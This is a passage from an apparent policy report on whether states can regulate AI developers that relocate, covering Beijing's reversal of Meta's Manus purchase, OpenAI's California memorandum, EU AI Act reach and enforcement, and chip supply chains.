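Xiao Hong, the main founder of Manus, started his first software company in Wuhan around 2015. According to a Chinese disputes lawyer's article for Chambers, a legal publisher, engineers at a Beijing company founded in 2022 developed the early version of Manus. A Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte, existed from about 2023, so Manus had a legal entity abroad before it released its agent in March 2025. Xiao still held 28 per cent of the Beijing company in early 2025.

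That spring, the Silicon Valley venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus. American rules in force since January 2025 restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies. *The Manus Decision* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that investors often respond by asking such companies to close their Chinese entities, move key staff abroad and stop serving Chinese customers. Manus took similar steps, closing its offices in Wuhan and Beijing, deleting its Chinese social media account and blocking visitors with Chinese internet addresses (Internet Governance Project, 2026). It seems to have left China mainly to gain access to American investment and customers, rather than to escape a Chinese sanction.

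Accounts differ on how many staff Manus left behind in China. TechNode (2025) reported in July that Manus had employed around 120 people there, laid off some of them and moved key technical employees to Singapore. UTS (2026), the University of Technology Sydney, says that 40 core engineers moved and the rest lost their jobs. The Decoder's *The startup behind Manus AI shuts down its entire China team* relayed a report that the company had closed its whole Chinese operation, where several dozen people had worked until the week before. The Chambers article cites media reports that most of the Chinese employees moved. Semafor wrote in December that the parent company still had offices in Beijing, whereas Morgan Lewis says it had dissolved its original Chinese entity.

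By December, Manus said it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. On 29 December it announced that it was joining Meta. The companies never disclosed the price, which press estimates put at $2 billion to $2.5 billion. According to Fortune (2025), Meta promised that there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests" and that Manus would end its services and operations in China. This suggests that Manus still had some operations there.

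### The order to undo the sale

In January 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would assess whether the deal complied with rules on technology exports, data transfers and investment. The Financial Times reported that in March officials summoned Xiao and his co-founder Ji Yichao to Beijing and did not allow them to leave the country (cited in Lim, 2026, *Beijing blocks US$2 billion sale of Singapore-based Manus to Meta*). The Wall Street Journal described the travel restriction as guidance rather than a formal ban, and the commerce ministry said it was unaware of the situation.

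The order came on 27 April from the office that reviews foreign investment for threats to national security. It prohibited foreign investment in the "Manus acquisition project" and told the parties to revoke the deal, as Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reported. *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a briefing by the law firm O'Melveny, notes that the order was a single sentence with no explanation. China had never before used its 2021 investment review rules to reverse a completed deal.

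Beijing's authority was not obvious, because an American company had bought a Singaporean one. The Chambers article reconstructs a possible argument:

- Chinese law covers foreign investment in China whether it is direct or indirect.
- Manus began in China, where its founders and engineers did the early development.
- The order refers to a "project" rather than a company, which may mean that officials treated the Beijing research and the Singapore business as one continuous undertaking.
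- Meta's purchase gave a foreign investor control of that undertaking, so officials could regard it as an indirect investment in China.

This fits what officials said when they began their review, that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology, according to Fortune (2026). But the third step is disputable. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* points out that the rules apply to transactions within Chinese territory, and the company Meta bought was outside it. No court will settle the question, because Chinese law makes these decisions final. By contrast, an American developer facing an export order could sue, as Legion did over Fable.

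Officials had considered other laws, but those would have been less useful. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, China's list of controlled technologies does not specifically cover AI agents or large language models, and export controls give officials no power to reverse a completed sale. The investment rules are much broader, but the law firm Withers notes that they set no specific penalty for failing to submit a deal for review. The most severe measure they allow, it says, is ordering the parties to restore things to how they were before the deal.

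Beijing therefore had a peak sanction but no fines below it, much like Ayres and Braithwaite's broadcasting regulator. It could still negotiate, because the rules let officials ask for changes or approve a deal with conditions. The Chambers piece suggests that such talks took place and failed, but the published order doesn't show whether they did.

### Why Meta and Manus obeyed

Meta said the purchase had "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected an appropriate resolution. It then began to separate the businesses, cutting Manus off from its internal data systems in June and telling its employees to stop using Manus tools, according to a memo described by Tolomia (2026). In August, Manus said it would soon be independent again and would have to delete data that some users had generated since the sale. CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks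 Meta deal* quotes Manus's explanation that regulators "in specific parts of the world" required this. Manus formally resumed independent operations on 1 September, just over four months after the order.

Chinese officials could not have seized the shares of a Singapore company themselves. Morgan Lewis argues that the officials' power to enforce such an order depends on the ties the parties still have to China, including the buyer's sales and suppliers there, the founders' families, and any remaining staff or customers. Meta could have lost advertising revenue from Chinese companies, which buy a lot of ads on its platforms even though China blocks them. The founders were personally exposed, especially if they really could not leave China.

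Neither company has explained which of these pressures mattered most. If it was the founders' position, the case has limited relevance to a frontier developer, because its leaders could avoid returning to the country they had left. If it was Meta's Chinese revenue, Beijing enforced the order through its leverage over the buyer, which it would not have had if the developer had moved without selling itself. Morgan Lewis accepts that a deal between founders with no personal ties to China and a buyer with no business there would be much harder to stop.

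Even a willing company can't completely reverse a merger like this one. Meta can return shares and delete files, but its engineers can't forget what they learned from working with Manus for months. An order to bring model weights back from abroad would have the same weakness, because a regulator might never be sure it had found every copy.

### Who owns Manus now

In July 2026, Manus's earlier investors were negotiating to buy the company back at the $2 billion valuation Meta had agreed to. The Chinese technology company Tencent would take the largest stake but not a majority, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Dina (2026) in *Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest shareholder*. Benchmark did not plan to take part, according to Inc. Russia's account of the same report.

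On 8 October, Butterfly Effect announced that it had raised more than $500 million. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars) reports that Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round. Three early backers, Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund, also took part. Reports of the round don't give anyone's stake, so it is unclear whether Tencent became the largest shareholder. The founders still run the company.

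Manus has stayed in Singapore. Both founders appeared at a product launch there in September, according to an AFP report carried in Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars*, so any limits on their travel seem to have ended. But the company is also rebuilding its links with China. *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*, from the Chinese state outlet Global Times, reports that the company is hiring people to develop products for the Chinese market. Manus has also considered incorporating a joint venture in China to prepare for a Hong Kong stock listing, which would not begin before 2027.

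The outcome shows that a home state can sometimes enforce its decisions against a company whose legal seat, leaders and most of its business have moved abroad. It is weaker evidence that the state can regulate such a company's daily conduct. Beijing blocked a change of ownership, which took a single decision at an obvious moment. It did not make Manus move back, change its product or submit to inspections in Singapore. If Beijing had wanted to fine Manus for unsafe conduct there, it might have struggled to collect, because the company had closed its offices and given up its customers in China.

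The Chinese government may prefer to act earlier next time. Lim cites a Bloomberg report that regulators planned to stop technology companies from accepting American capital without approval, and had already told the AI developers Moonshot AI and StepFun not to do so. A company that never takes foreign money has less reason to leave, and if it stays, officials don't have to pursue it abroad.

The order could also make leaving less worthwhile for other Chinese companies. Under the American investment rules, a company that had cut its ties with China could argue that it was no longer Chinese. Morgan Lewis warns that American regulators may now treat Beijing's power over Manus as evidence against that argument. A founder could close offices, lay off staff and give up the Chinese market, and the new investors could still face restrictions.

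### OpenAI and the threat to leave California

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit in California and later added a business to raise money. In 2025, it wanted to turn that business into a public benefit corporation, a company that can issue ordinary shares but has a stated public purpose. $19 billion of promised investment depended on the change. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing the plan because it affected charitable assets, and a coalition of foundations, nonprofits and labour unions wanted California to block it.

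In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California if the state created regulatory obstacles. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* also reported the company's response that it had no concrete plans to move. Both could be true, and outsiders could not tell how serious the discussion was, as with HSBC's talk of Hong Kong.

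In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told Attorney General Rob Bonta that he wanted the company to stay, and that it would neither leave nor sue even if Bonta blocked the restructuring. According to Asianet Newsable's account of a later Wall Street Journal report, Bonta had been ready to sue but held back after OpenAI agreed to several conditions. San Francisco's mayor had also called Bonta to stress that OpenAI remained in the city, and the company had spent months describing its importance to California's economy.

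If Bonta believed Altman, the explicit threat had ended before the two sides signed their agreement. But the state still had an economic interest in OpenAI, so the automatic pressure that Culpepper and Reinke describe remained.

Leaving California would have been a poor way for OpenAI to get the permission it needed quickly to secure its funding. A new headquarters in Texas would not have removed Delaware's attorney general from the case. California's attorney general also had authority over charitable assets in the state, so OpenAI could not simply have moved them to avoid his review. The threat to leave was therefore less credible as a way to escape the review, though California still had reason to worry about losing the company's jobs later.

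### What the memorandum says about moving

In a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI dated 27 October 2025, Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, provided that the information OpenAI had given him was accurate and complete (California Attorney General, 2025).

Under the first clause on relocation, OpenAI will keep its nonprofit's headquarters in California and have the new corporation's headquarters there too. The clause makes this subject to the nonprofit board's ability to advance its mission and to both boards' duties under Delaware law. If the directors decided in good faith that moving would serve the mission, they could argue that the clause allowed it.

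A later clause requires the nonprofit to give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to moving either headquarters out of California. The notice must contain every material fact, and the 21 days do not start until it does. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposed move at the nonprofit's expense. But the memorandum gives him no explicit right to veto the move and sets no penalty for going ahead.

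Twenty-one days' notice would still give Bonta or a successor time to go to court before the move happened, and OpenAI agreed that San Francisco's Superior Court would hear any disputes. The attorney general could argue that the first clause was a binding promise and that the board had no adequate reason to break it. OpenAI could reply that a clause on how to announce a departure would be pointless if departure were forbidden. It is uncertain how a judge would rule. OpenAI cannot cancel the memorandum on its own, because ending it requires both parties' written consent.

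The two clauses also cover only headquarters. They do not require OpenAI to keep a certain number of researchers, train its models or build its data centres in California. The memorandum's preamble says the company will keep increasing its hiring in the state, but gives no number. OpenAI could keep its executives in San Francisco and put most of its new research elsewhere without triggering the notice requirement.

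It is unclear how much the reported threat helped OpenAI. Bonta did not block the restructuring, which was OpenAI's main aim, but he obtained commitments on safety and control. The nonprofit can appoint and remove the corporation's directors, who must consider only the company's mission when deciding safety and security questions. A safety committee can halt the release of a model.

Some of these concessions required little change from OpenAI. It had agreed in May, months before the report about leaving, that the nonprofit would keep control, and according to the memorandum, the committee already had the power to halt releases. Bonta might have accepted similar terms from a company that had never mentioned moving, because a lawsuit would have been slow and he could have lost. Measuring the threat's effect would require knowing what he would have demanded without it.

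### Incorporation and place of operation

OpenAI's nonprofit and its new corporation are both Delaware companies with headquarters in California. In the United States, the law of the state of incorporation generally governs a company's internal affairs, such as what directors owe to shareholders and who can vote on a merger. Which other laws apply depends on where the company employs people, owns property or sells its products.

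The memorandum applies Delaware law to the directors' decisions, but it bases the attorney general's authority on a California statute that covers out-of-state nonprofits if they do business or hold assets in California. Reincorporating in Nevada would change the law that applies to the directors' decisions but would not affect the attorney general's authority under the California statute.

| Move by a company like OpenAI | What changes | What stays the same |
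|---|---|---|
| Reincorporates in Nevada | Nevada law replaces Delaware law on directors and shareholders | California's rules for local offices, charitable assets and sales |
| Moves its headquarters to Texas | California loses jobs, tax revenue and easy access to executives and records | Delaware corporate law, and California's rules for products sold there |
| Stops selling in California | California's product rules no longer apply to new sales | California's rules for any offices and charitable assets that remain |

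A rule for products sold in California applies to sellers wherever they are incorporated. The state's Zero Emission Vehicle mandate, for example, covers carmakers incorporated elsewhere. California's AI statute likewise does not require a developer to be a California corporation. Reincorporating would therefore add legal fees and do almost nothing to help a developer avoid such rules.

The legal seat matters more when a law refers to it. The current exemption from the global minimum tax covers only groups with an American parent company, so a developer that moved its parent company abroad could lose it. The move might also give the president more power over the developer, because IEEPA would cover far more of its dealings once it was a foreign company.

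### Would the researchers go?

A developer can have its lawyers move its legal seat, but it has to persuade its researchers to relocate. Manus moved only a small team. If the UTS figures are right, a third of its Chinese staff went to Singapore, yet the company had 105 employees within about six months and its revenue kept growing. Because Manus chose whom to transfer and laid off the rest, the figures don't show how many would have agreed to go.

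A frontier developer would have a harder time. OpenAI's memorandum refers to thousands of jobs in California and credits much of the company's growth to the talent there, though both sides had reasons to flatter the state. Large training runs also depend on specialists who have worked together. If a developer needs five particular engineers, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing to move, the chance of getting all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. In practice their decisions would be linked, because colleagues might follow a respected leader abroad, or refuse together and join a nearby competitor.

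OpenAI and Anthropic have both expanded in London while keeping their headquarters in San Francisco. These offices let them hire people who don't want to live in the United States or can't get a visa. They also put some staff and records within reach of British officials, without weakening American authority over the parent company. An office abroad makes a later move easier, because the developer already has managers, premises and a reputation there. But researchers in London who run experiments on American computers would remain within the American government's reach.

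Authorities can still reach staff who move abroad through the places they visit and the families they leave behind, as the Manus founders discovered. Staff are also free to change employers. OpenAI has to notify California's attorney general before it moves its headquarters, but a group of its researchers could resign and start a company in London without giving any such notice.

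## Market access as a hold on foreign developers

OpenAI and Anthropic have never been headquartered in the European Union, so the EU can't seize their main assets or stop them from moving. But it can set the terms on which they sell to about 450 million people. American officials would be in the same position if a developer moved abroad but kept its American customers.

### Whom the AI Act covers

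Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers every provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, even for free. The Act also covers foreign AI systems if people in the EU use their output. As with California's rules for products sold there, a developer would gain little by moving its legal seat or servers if it kept selling to Europeans.

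However, the Act only starts to apply when a company puts a model on the market, and it exempts the research, testing and development that come before. European officials could not use it to halt a training run in Texas or inspect a model that its developer kept for its own use there.

Before placing a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, a developer based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it. Under Article 54 of the EU AI Act, the representative checks that the developer has drawn up its technical documentation and met its other obligations, keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years, and answers requests from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the law, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. This gives officials someone to question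 and an early warning of violations, but little to seize, because Article 54 does not require the representative to hold any of the developer's assets or guarantee its fines.

Many developers also reach customers through other companies. The law firm Freshfields explains how the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) treat these cases. If another company builds an American developer's model into a product for the EU market, the developer usually counts as the model's provider. But if the developer has clearly ruled out such use, the other company takes over the provider's duties, even though it did not train the model and may know little about how it works.

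Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, looked for ways to earn money from Europe while arguably staying outside the EU AI Act. A company could run its AI system outside the EU and send the output to an employee who is also outside the EU, who would make the final decision about a European customer. The company could then claim that the customer had received a human decision rather than the output of an AI system. The Act's drafters foresaw part of this problem, and they wrote in its preamble that the law should cover output intended for use in the EU. Yew and colleagues had little evidence of companies doing this, because the Act was new. The approach would suit a firm that screens job applicants better than one that answers millions of chatbot users instantly, because an employee has to make each decision.

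### When one market's rules spread

The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for companies adopting EU rules worldwide because that is cheaper than keeping a separate European version. It is a variant of the California effect, which David Vogel described in 1995. When California required warnings on products containing certain toxic chemicals, many manufacturers chose to label everything rather than label only the goods bound for California or stop selling there.

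Josephson's *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* summarises the five conditions in Bradford's 2020 book: market size, regulatory capacity, stringent standards, inelastic targets and non-divisibility. Frontier models meet some of these conditions much better than others.

**Market size** matters in comparison with other markets, because a company will accept more regulation to keep a more valuable one. European demand for AI is close to American demand by some measures. In a European Investment Bank survey reported in Világgazdaság's *Amerika már kaszál a mesterséges intelligenciával, Európa csak próbálkozik* (2026), 67 per cent of EU firms used generative AI, compared with 71 per cent of American firms. *Europe vs the US* (Rama, 2026) found that the gap in adoption almost disappears in data from the payments company Stripe. But American firms put the technology to more uses.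 In the bank's survey, 50 per cent of them used it in marketing and sales, compared with 34 per cent of EU firms.

American developers depend on the European market, but Europe also depends on them. Rama notes that no European model is in the top 20 of either of two leading rankings. If the American developers withdrew, their European customers would struggle to find an equal replacement and would complain to their politicians.

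**Regulatory capacity** means the expertise and resources to detect violations and the authority to punish them. The EU has long experience of fining technology companies, but the Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, so developers have had little time to learn how it will use its powers. The Commission will also need specialists to judge developers' safety tests, and developers want to hire the same people.

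**Stringent standards** require political will. The EU showed that will by passing the Act, but it has since softened parts of the law. A 2026 amendment lets the Commission limit some duties for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The amendment does not affect the rules for frontier models, but it may encourage their developers to ask for similar relief.

A target is **inelastic** if a company can't avoid the rule by moving what the rule covers. Customers are a good target because a dentist in Lyon stays there when her software supplier moves to Texas, whereas a training run is a poor one because the developer can move it. The EU therefore chose the right target for a host market when it tied the Act to sales, although this gives it no say over models that developers don't sell there.

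**Non-divisibility** is the most doubtful condition. It holds when making two versions costs more than giving everyone the stricter one. Training a separate frontier model for Europe would be extremely expensive, so a rule about training data could change the model that everyone uses. A developer also needs to run a safety test only once, and the findings are true in every country. But it can cheaply vary its filters, age checks, features and paperwork by country, or leave a product out of Europe.

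Before the EU had settled the final text of the Act, Josephson estimated the chance of a California effect at about 80 per cent each for rules on personal data in training and rules resembling the draft Act. He put it at only about 20 per cent for rules that apply above a certain amount of training computation. One reason was that a developer could save a copy of the model partway through training and sell that less capable version in the strict market.

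The early evidence is limited. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that developers worldwide still use the vocabulary of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. The AI Act had little visible influence on their policies. Only Mistral, a French company, mentioned the Act explicitly, in a supplementary document. But the effects of a safety rule are unlikely to appear in privacy policies, and the study came out nine months before the Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models.

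### Complying, paying or withdrawing

The Brussels effect is about whether a company that follows EU rules in Europe will also follow them elsewhere, which is a separate question from whether it has reason to follow them in Europe at all.

Suppose a developer has revenue of $50 billion a year, $10 billion of it from the EU. Serving European customers costs half of that $10 billion, so withdrawing would lose the developer $5 billion a year. Complying with a European rule would cost $2 billion, once. The fine for ignoring the rule is $1.5 billion, which is 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, the usual maximum for providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

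| Choice | Cost after one year ($ billion) | Cost after three years ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 2 | 2 |
| Ignore the rule and pay one fine | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ignore the rule and pay a fine every year | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Withdraw from the EU | 5 | 15 |

The European market is worth far more to a foreign developer than the cost of complying with European rules, so any threat to leave would be a bluff. The weak point in enforcement is a single fine, because a developer that expects only one will pay it and keep breaking the rules.

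The Commission could change the result by fining the developer again, since two fines cost more than complying. The developer would have to expect both fines, however. The Commission could also threaten the developer's sales, because the Act lets it restrict a model or have it withdrawn. The fine and a one-year ban would together cost the developer $6.5 billion, so it would comply if it thought the chance of both was above about 31 per cent.

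A smaller European share would make leaving more attractive. If the EU provided only 4 per cent of revenue, a year's absence would cost $1 billion. That is less than the fine, which would stay the same because it depends on worldwide revenue. Leaving for a year would cost as much as the fine if the European share were 6 per cent. For a three-year absence, that break-even share falls to 2 per cent, because the developer loses its European profit each year. A jurisdiction that provides very little of a developer's revenue therefore can't expect the developer to stay if it imposes a heavy fine.

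The $2 billion figure is deliberately high. Yew and colleagues cite estimates of up to €400,000 for making some systems or models comply with the Act. A frontier developer might spend many times that and still pay less than any large fine. Costs in the billions are more likely to come from a rule that delays a major release or forces the developer to retrain a model. The developer would then have reason to keep good records and appoint its representative, but to break the rule that mattered most for safety.

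### Italy suspends ChatGPT

Italy tested this kind of leverage before the AI Act existed. On 30 March 2023, the Garante, its data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had shown no legal basis for collecting personal data to train ChatGPT and did not check users' ages. OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, but it blocked Italian users rather than ignore the order.

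The Garante then listed what OpenAI would have to do to return. OpenAI published more information about its use of data, added an age check and gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. It restored the service on 28 April. Some of these changes applied only to Europeans, but in the same week OpenAI gave all users the option to turn off their chat history. The Italian order may therefore have had a small Brussels effect.

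The suspension worked within a month, although Italy was a small part of OpenAI's market. OpenAI was probably also concerned about other European regulators, which had begun asking similar questions. The changes were easy to make, too. If the Garante had insisted that OpenAI retrain its model without Italians' data, the company might have stayed away longer.

The fine came much later and had less effect. In December 2024, the Garante ordered OpenAI to pay €15 million and run a public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, saying the sum was disproportionate and nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period. OpenAI had entered the market without a European office, but by then it had set up an Irish company to serve European users. This gave it a local regulator in Ireland, to which the Garante passed the rest of the case.

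### Altman's remark about leaving

In May 2023, while the European Parliament was working on the AI Act, Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. He worried that the draft would classify models such as the one behind ChatGPT as high-risk. Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, accused him of blackmail. Two days after the remark, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

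OpenAI has since expanded in Europe, with offices in several EU cities. In July 2025 it signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which Meta refused to sign. As OpenAI had wanted, the final Act did not treat every general-purpose model as high-risk, and it created a separate set of duties for such models. But OpenAI had also lobbied for changes through ordinary channels, as had many European firms and governments, so the outcome can't be attributed to the threat alone. The threat was also weak by the calculation above, since OpenAI would have given up a growing market to avoid duties that it later accepted.

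### Products held back from Europe

A company can withhold some products from Europe while selling others there. Meta has kept Facebook and Instagram in Europe but held back some of its AI. In July 2024, it said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which process images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. The licence for its Llama 3.2 models that September withheld rights to the multimodal versions from people living in the EU and companies based there, but Europeans could still use other companies' products that contained them. Llama 4 came with a similar exclusion in April 2025, a few weeks after Meta introduced a text-only version of its AI assistant in the EU.

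Meta gave up little by doing this, because it distributed the Llama models free and kept its European advertising revenue. A company can lose very little by withdrawing one product from a market, even when it would lose a huge amount by leaving that market entirely.

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Britain, examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of them in the EU and 7 per cent in Britain. For Meta alone, the figures were about 26 and 15 per cent.

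The study found 68 delays and non-releases and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation, chiefly data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any, though its data end before the Commission could enforce the relevant rules. Britain and the EU have broadly similar privacy laws, so GovAI attributes much of the difference in releases between them to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how those laws apply to language models. GovAI had to infer the reasons for delays and non-releases from public sources, including the companies' own statements.

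Most delays also did little to keep the best models from Europeans. Only one delay in the EU involved the top-ranked model of the time. Claude 3 Opus reached Anthropic's web app in Europe 71 days late, but European software developers had access from the first day. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in either market.

Later in 2026, the delays affected assistants that can act on a user's behalf. ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* reported that Apple released a new version of Siri in September but kept it off iPhones, iPads and watches in the EU. Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026) reported that Meta's Muse and OpenAI's assistant, dots, were also largely missing from the EU in mid-October.

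Apple blames the delay of its new Siri in Europe on the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that requires the largest platforms to open their systems to rivals. According to iDNES.cz's *Chytřejší Siri s AI se v Evropě zatím odkládá*, Apple says regulators want it to give every company's AI nearly unlimited access to users' devices, including the ability to read messages and make purchases. The Commission replied that withholding Siri was Apple's decision alone. European Mac owners do get the new assistant. The EU has designated the iPhone's and iPad's operating systems under the law but not the Mac's, so Apple could withhold Siri almost exactly where the law applies. This is strong evidence that a developer can withhold an AI product from the devices a law covers and still offer it on others.

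Some observers suspect that companies delay products to get the rules changed. According to SMARTmania's *Těšíte se na Siri AI?*, Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman believes Apple hopes frustrated customers will put pressure on the Commission, and he expects a delay of about five months at best. CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic relations, reported that European policymakers had the same suspicion when Google, Apple and Meta held back earlier products. It also reported the companies' reply that they were only being careful. Google's AI search summaries, one of those products, reached several EU countries in March 2025, ten months after their American launch.

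A company may have both motives, and outsiders can't tell them apart from the delay alone. Either way, withholding one product is a cheaper and more believable threat than leaving Europe. It also complies with the law, and if the product would have been unsafe, withholding it achieves the regulator's aim.

### Companies with nothing in Europe to lose

Binance wanted American customers, so it could not ignore American law indefinitely. But a company with no assets in Europe and no wish to sell there can ignore a European fine.

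Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool for searching them. Its database includes Europeans who never agreed to be in it. In 2022, data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview says that it has no customers or place of business in the EU and that the GDPR does not apply to it. It has not paid the fines, which total almost €96 million, and the regulators have found no way to collect them.

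A legal victory over a foreign developer may change little, as Britain's case against Clearview shows. The British regulator fined the company £7.5 million in 2022, but a tribunal overturned the fine the next year for lack of jurisdiction. In October 2025, a higher tribunal ruled that the regulator did have jurisdiction and sent the case back. Even if the regulator wins, it will have to collect the money from a company in the United States.

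Officials and campaigners have therefore turned to the people who run Clearview. The Dutch regulator said in 2024 that it was looking into whether it could hold the directors personally responsible. In October 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, noting that the managers could face consequences if they travelled to Europe. A frontier developer with European revenue is a far easier target than Clearview. If it gave up that revenue, its models could still affect Europeans, much as Clearview still holds their photographs.

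DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, lost only part of its access to Italian users. In January 2025, its chatbot became one of the most downloaded apps in Italy, and the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the companies behind it what they did with personal data. They answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores on 29 January, and the next day the Garante ordered the companies to stop processing Italians' data. Some people could still use the website or a copy of the app they had already installed.

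A regulator that can't reach a foreign developer can turn to the app stores, whose owners have a great deal to lose in Europe. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content and asked them to consider blocking it. DeepSeek has also become more cooperative. Italy's competition authority had opened a separate case because the chatbot did not warn users clearly enough that it could invent facts, and closed it in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised better warnings. DeepSeek had stopped behaving as if Italy had no authority over it, though promising clearer warnings is much easier than changing where it stores its data.

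### Open weights

The Garante's order could not recall DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model that month under a licence that lets anyone copy and modify them. An Italian company could download the files and run them on its own computers without further contact with DeepSeek.

Market access gives a regulator little leverage over a foreign developer of open-weight models. The developer may earn nothing from European users and so lose nothing if the EU bans its models. A ban also does not delete copies that people already have, and the developer cannot repair a dangerous flaw in those copies. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) warns that keeping a hazardous model private protects people only until open models catch up, after which anyone can run a comparable model without safeguards. It adds that open models come overwhelmingly from American and Chinese developers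 and Europe has very little influence over them.

A foreign provider that publishes its model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence does not need a European representative, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That threshold should bring the largest open models under the full rules, but it does not make a developer in Hangzhou any easier to fine. Yew and colleagues also warn of "open-washing", in which a company claims the benefits of openness while withholding documentation or publishing a model that hardly anyone else can afford to run.

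The EU can still regulate businesses that use open models within its borders, because the Act covers anyone there who deploys an AI system professionally. Regulators can find and fine a hospital or bank, so it will hesitate to use a model they have banned. Officials could also ask the websites that host the files to remove them. Neither measure would do much to stop a criminal with a private copy. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined references to the law on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. It concluded that even well-meaning developers need clearer guidance on what the Act covers, and suggested that such sites provide automated checks and documentation templates.

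By excluding European companies from its licences, Meta may have shifted the provider's duties to anyone who builds a Llama model into a product for Europe. But the model files were on the internet, and a licence clause does not stop people from copying them.

### Pressure from Washington

Even a regulator with full legal authority over a developer may hesitate to act if the developer's home state threatens to retaliate. The United States threatened to tax foreign investors to get its companies exempted from much of the global minimum tax, and it has used similar pressure against European technology rules.

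In February 2025, President Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and regulations burdened American companies. In August, he threatened substantial new tariffs on countries that kept such rules. That December, after the EU fined the social media platform X €120 million, the US Trade Representative named Spotify, SAP, Mistral and other European companies that could face fees or restrictions in America. The State Department also barred Breton, who had left the Commission in 2024, from entering the United States, accusing him of pressing American platforms to censor speech.

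The Supreme Court's decision against the president's emergency tariffs did not end these threats. The Trade Representative can still impose tariffs under section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 in response to foreign practices that unreasonably burden American commerce. This process is slower because it requires an investigation, but Congress has clearly authorized it.

The threats have not stopped European enforcement. The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025, less than two weeks after the president's August warning, and fined X three months later. In November 2025, however, the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. European companies had asked for a delay too, and the technical standards they needed were late, so American pressure was at most one of several causes. It is even harder to tell whether that pressure kept officials from opening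 some cases.

These threats change the withdrawal calculation because the EU now has costs to weigh too. In the example, a $1.5 billion fine was too small to make the developer comply. A larger penalty might make it comply but provoke tariffs that cost European exporters far more than $1.5 billion. Those exporters, who have nothing to do with AI, would then lobby the Commission to back down. The president's August threat also included restrictions on exports of American technology and chips.

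## Chip supply as a hold on developers

Chip export controls can hurt a developer even after it has moved everything out of the country that imposes them. How much they hurt depends on how soon the lack of new chips affects the developer and whether it can buy equivalent chips elsewhere.

### Who makes AI chips

The most advanced chips depend on machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML makes all of these machines. TSMC uses them, mostly in Taiwan, to make chips designed by Nvidia and others. It then combines each chip with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that keep the chip supplied with data.

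The table is based on *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) and *Geopolitics of AI*, two overviews from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures computing power. The shares are for late 2025.

| Step | Main companies | Share | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | ASML | All | Netherlands |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Nearly all leading AI chips | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Most of the supply | South Korea (the first two), United States |
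| Chip design | Nvidia | Over 66% of AI computing capacity in use | United States |
| Ownership of finished chips | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71% of AI computing capacity | United States |

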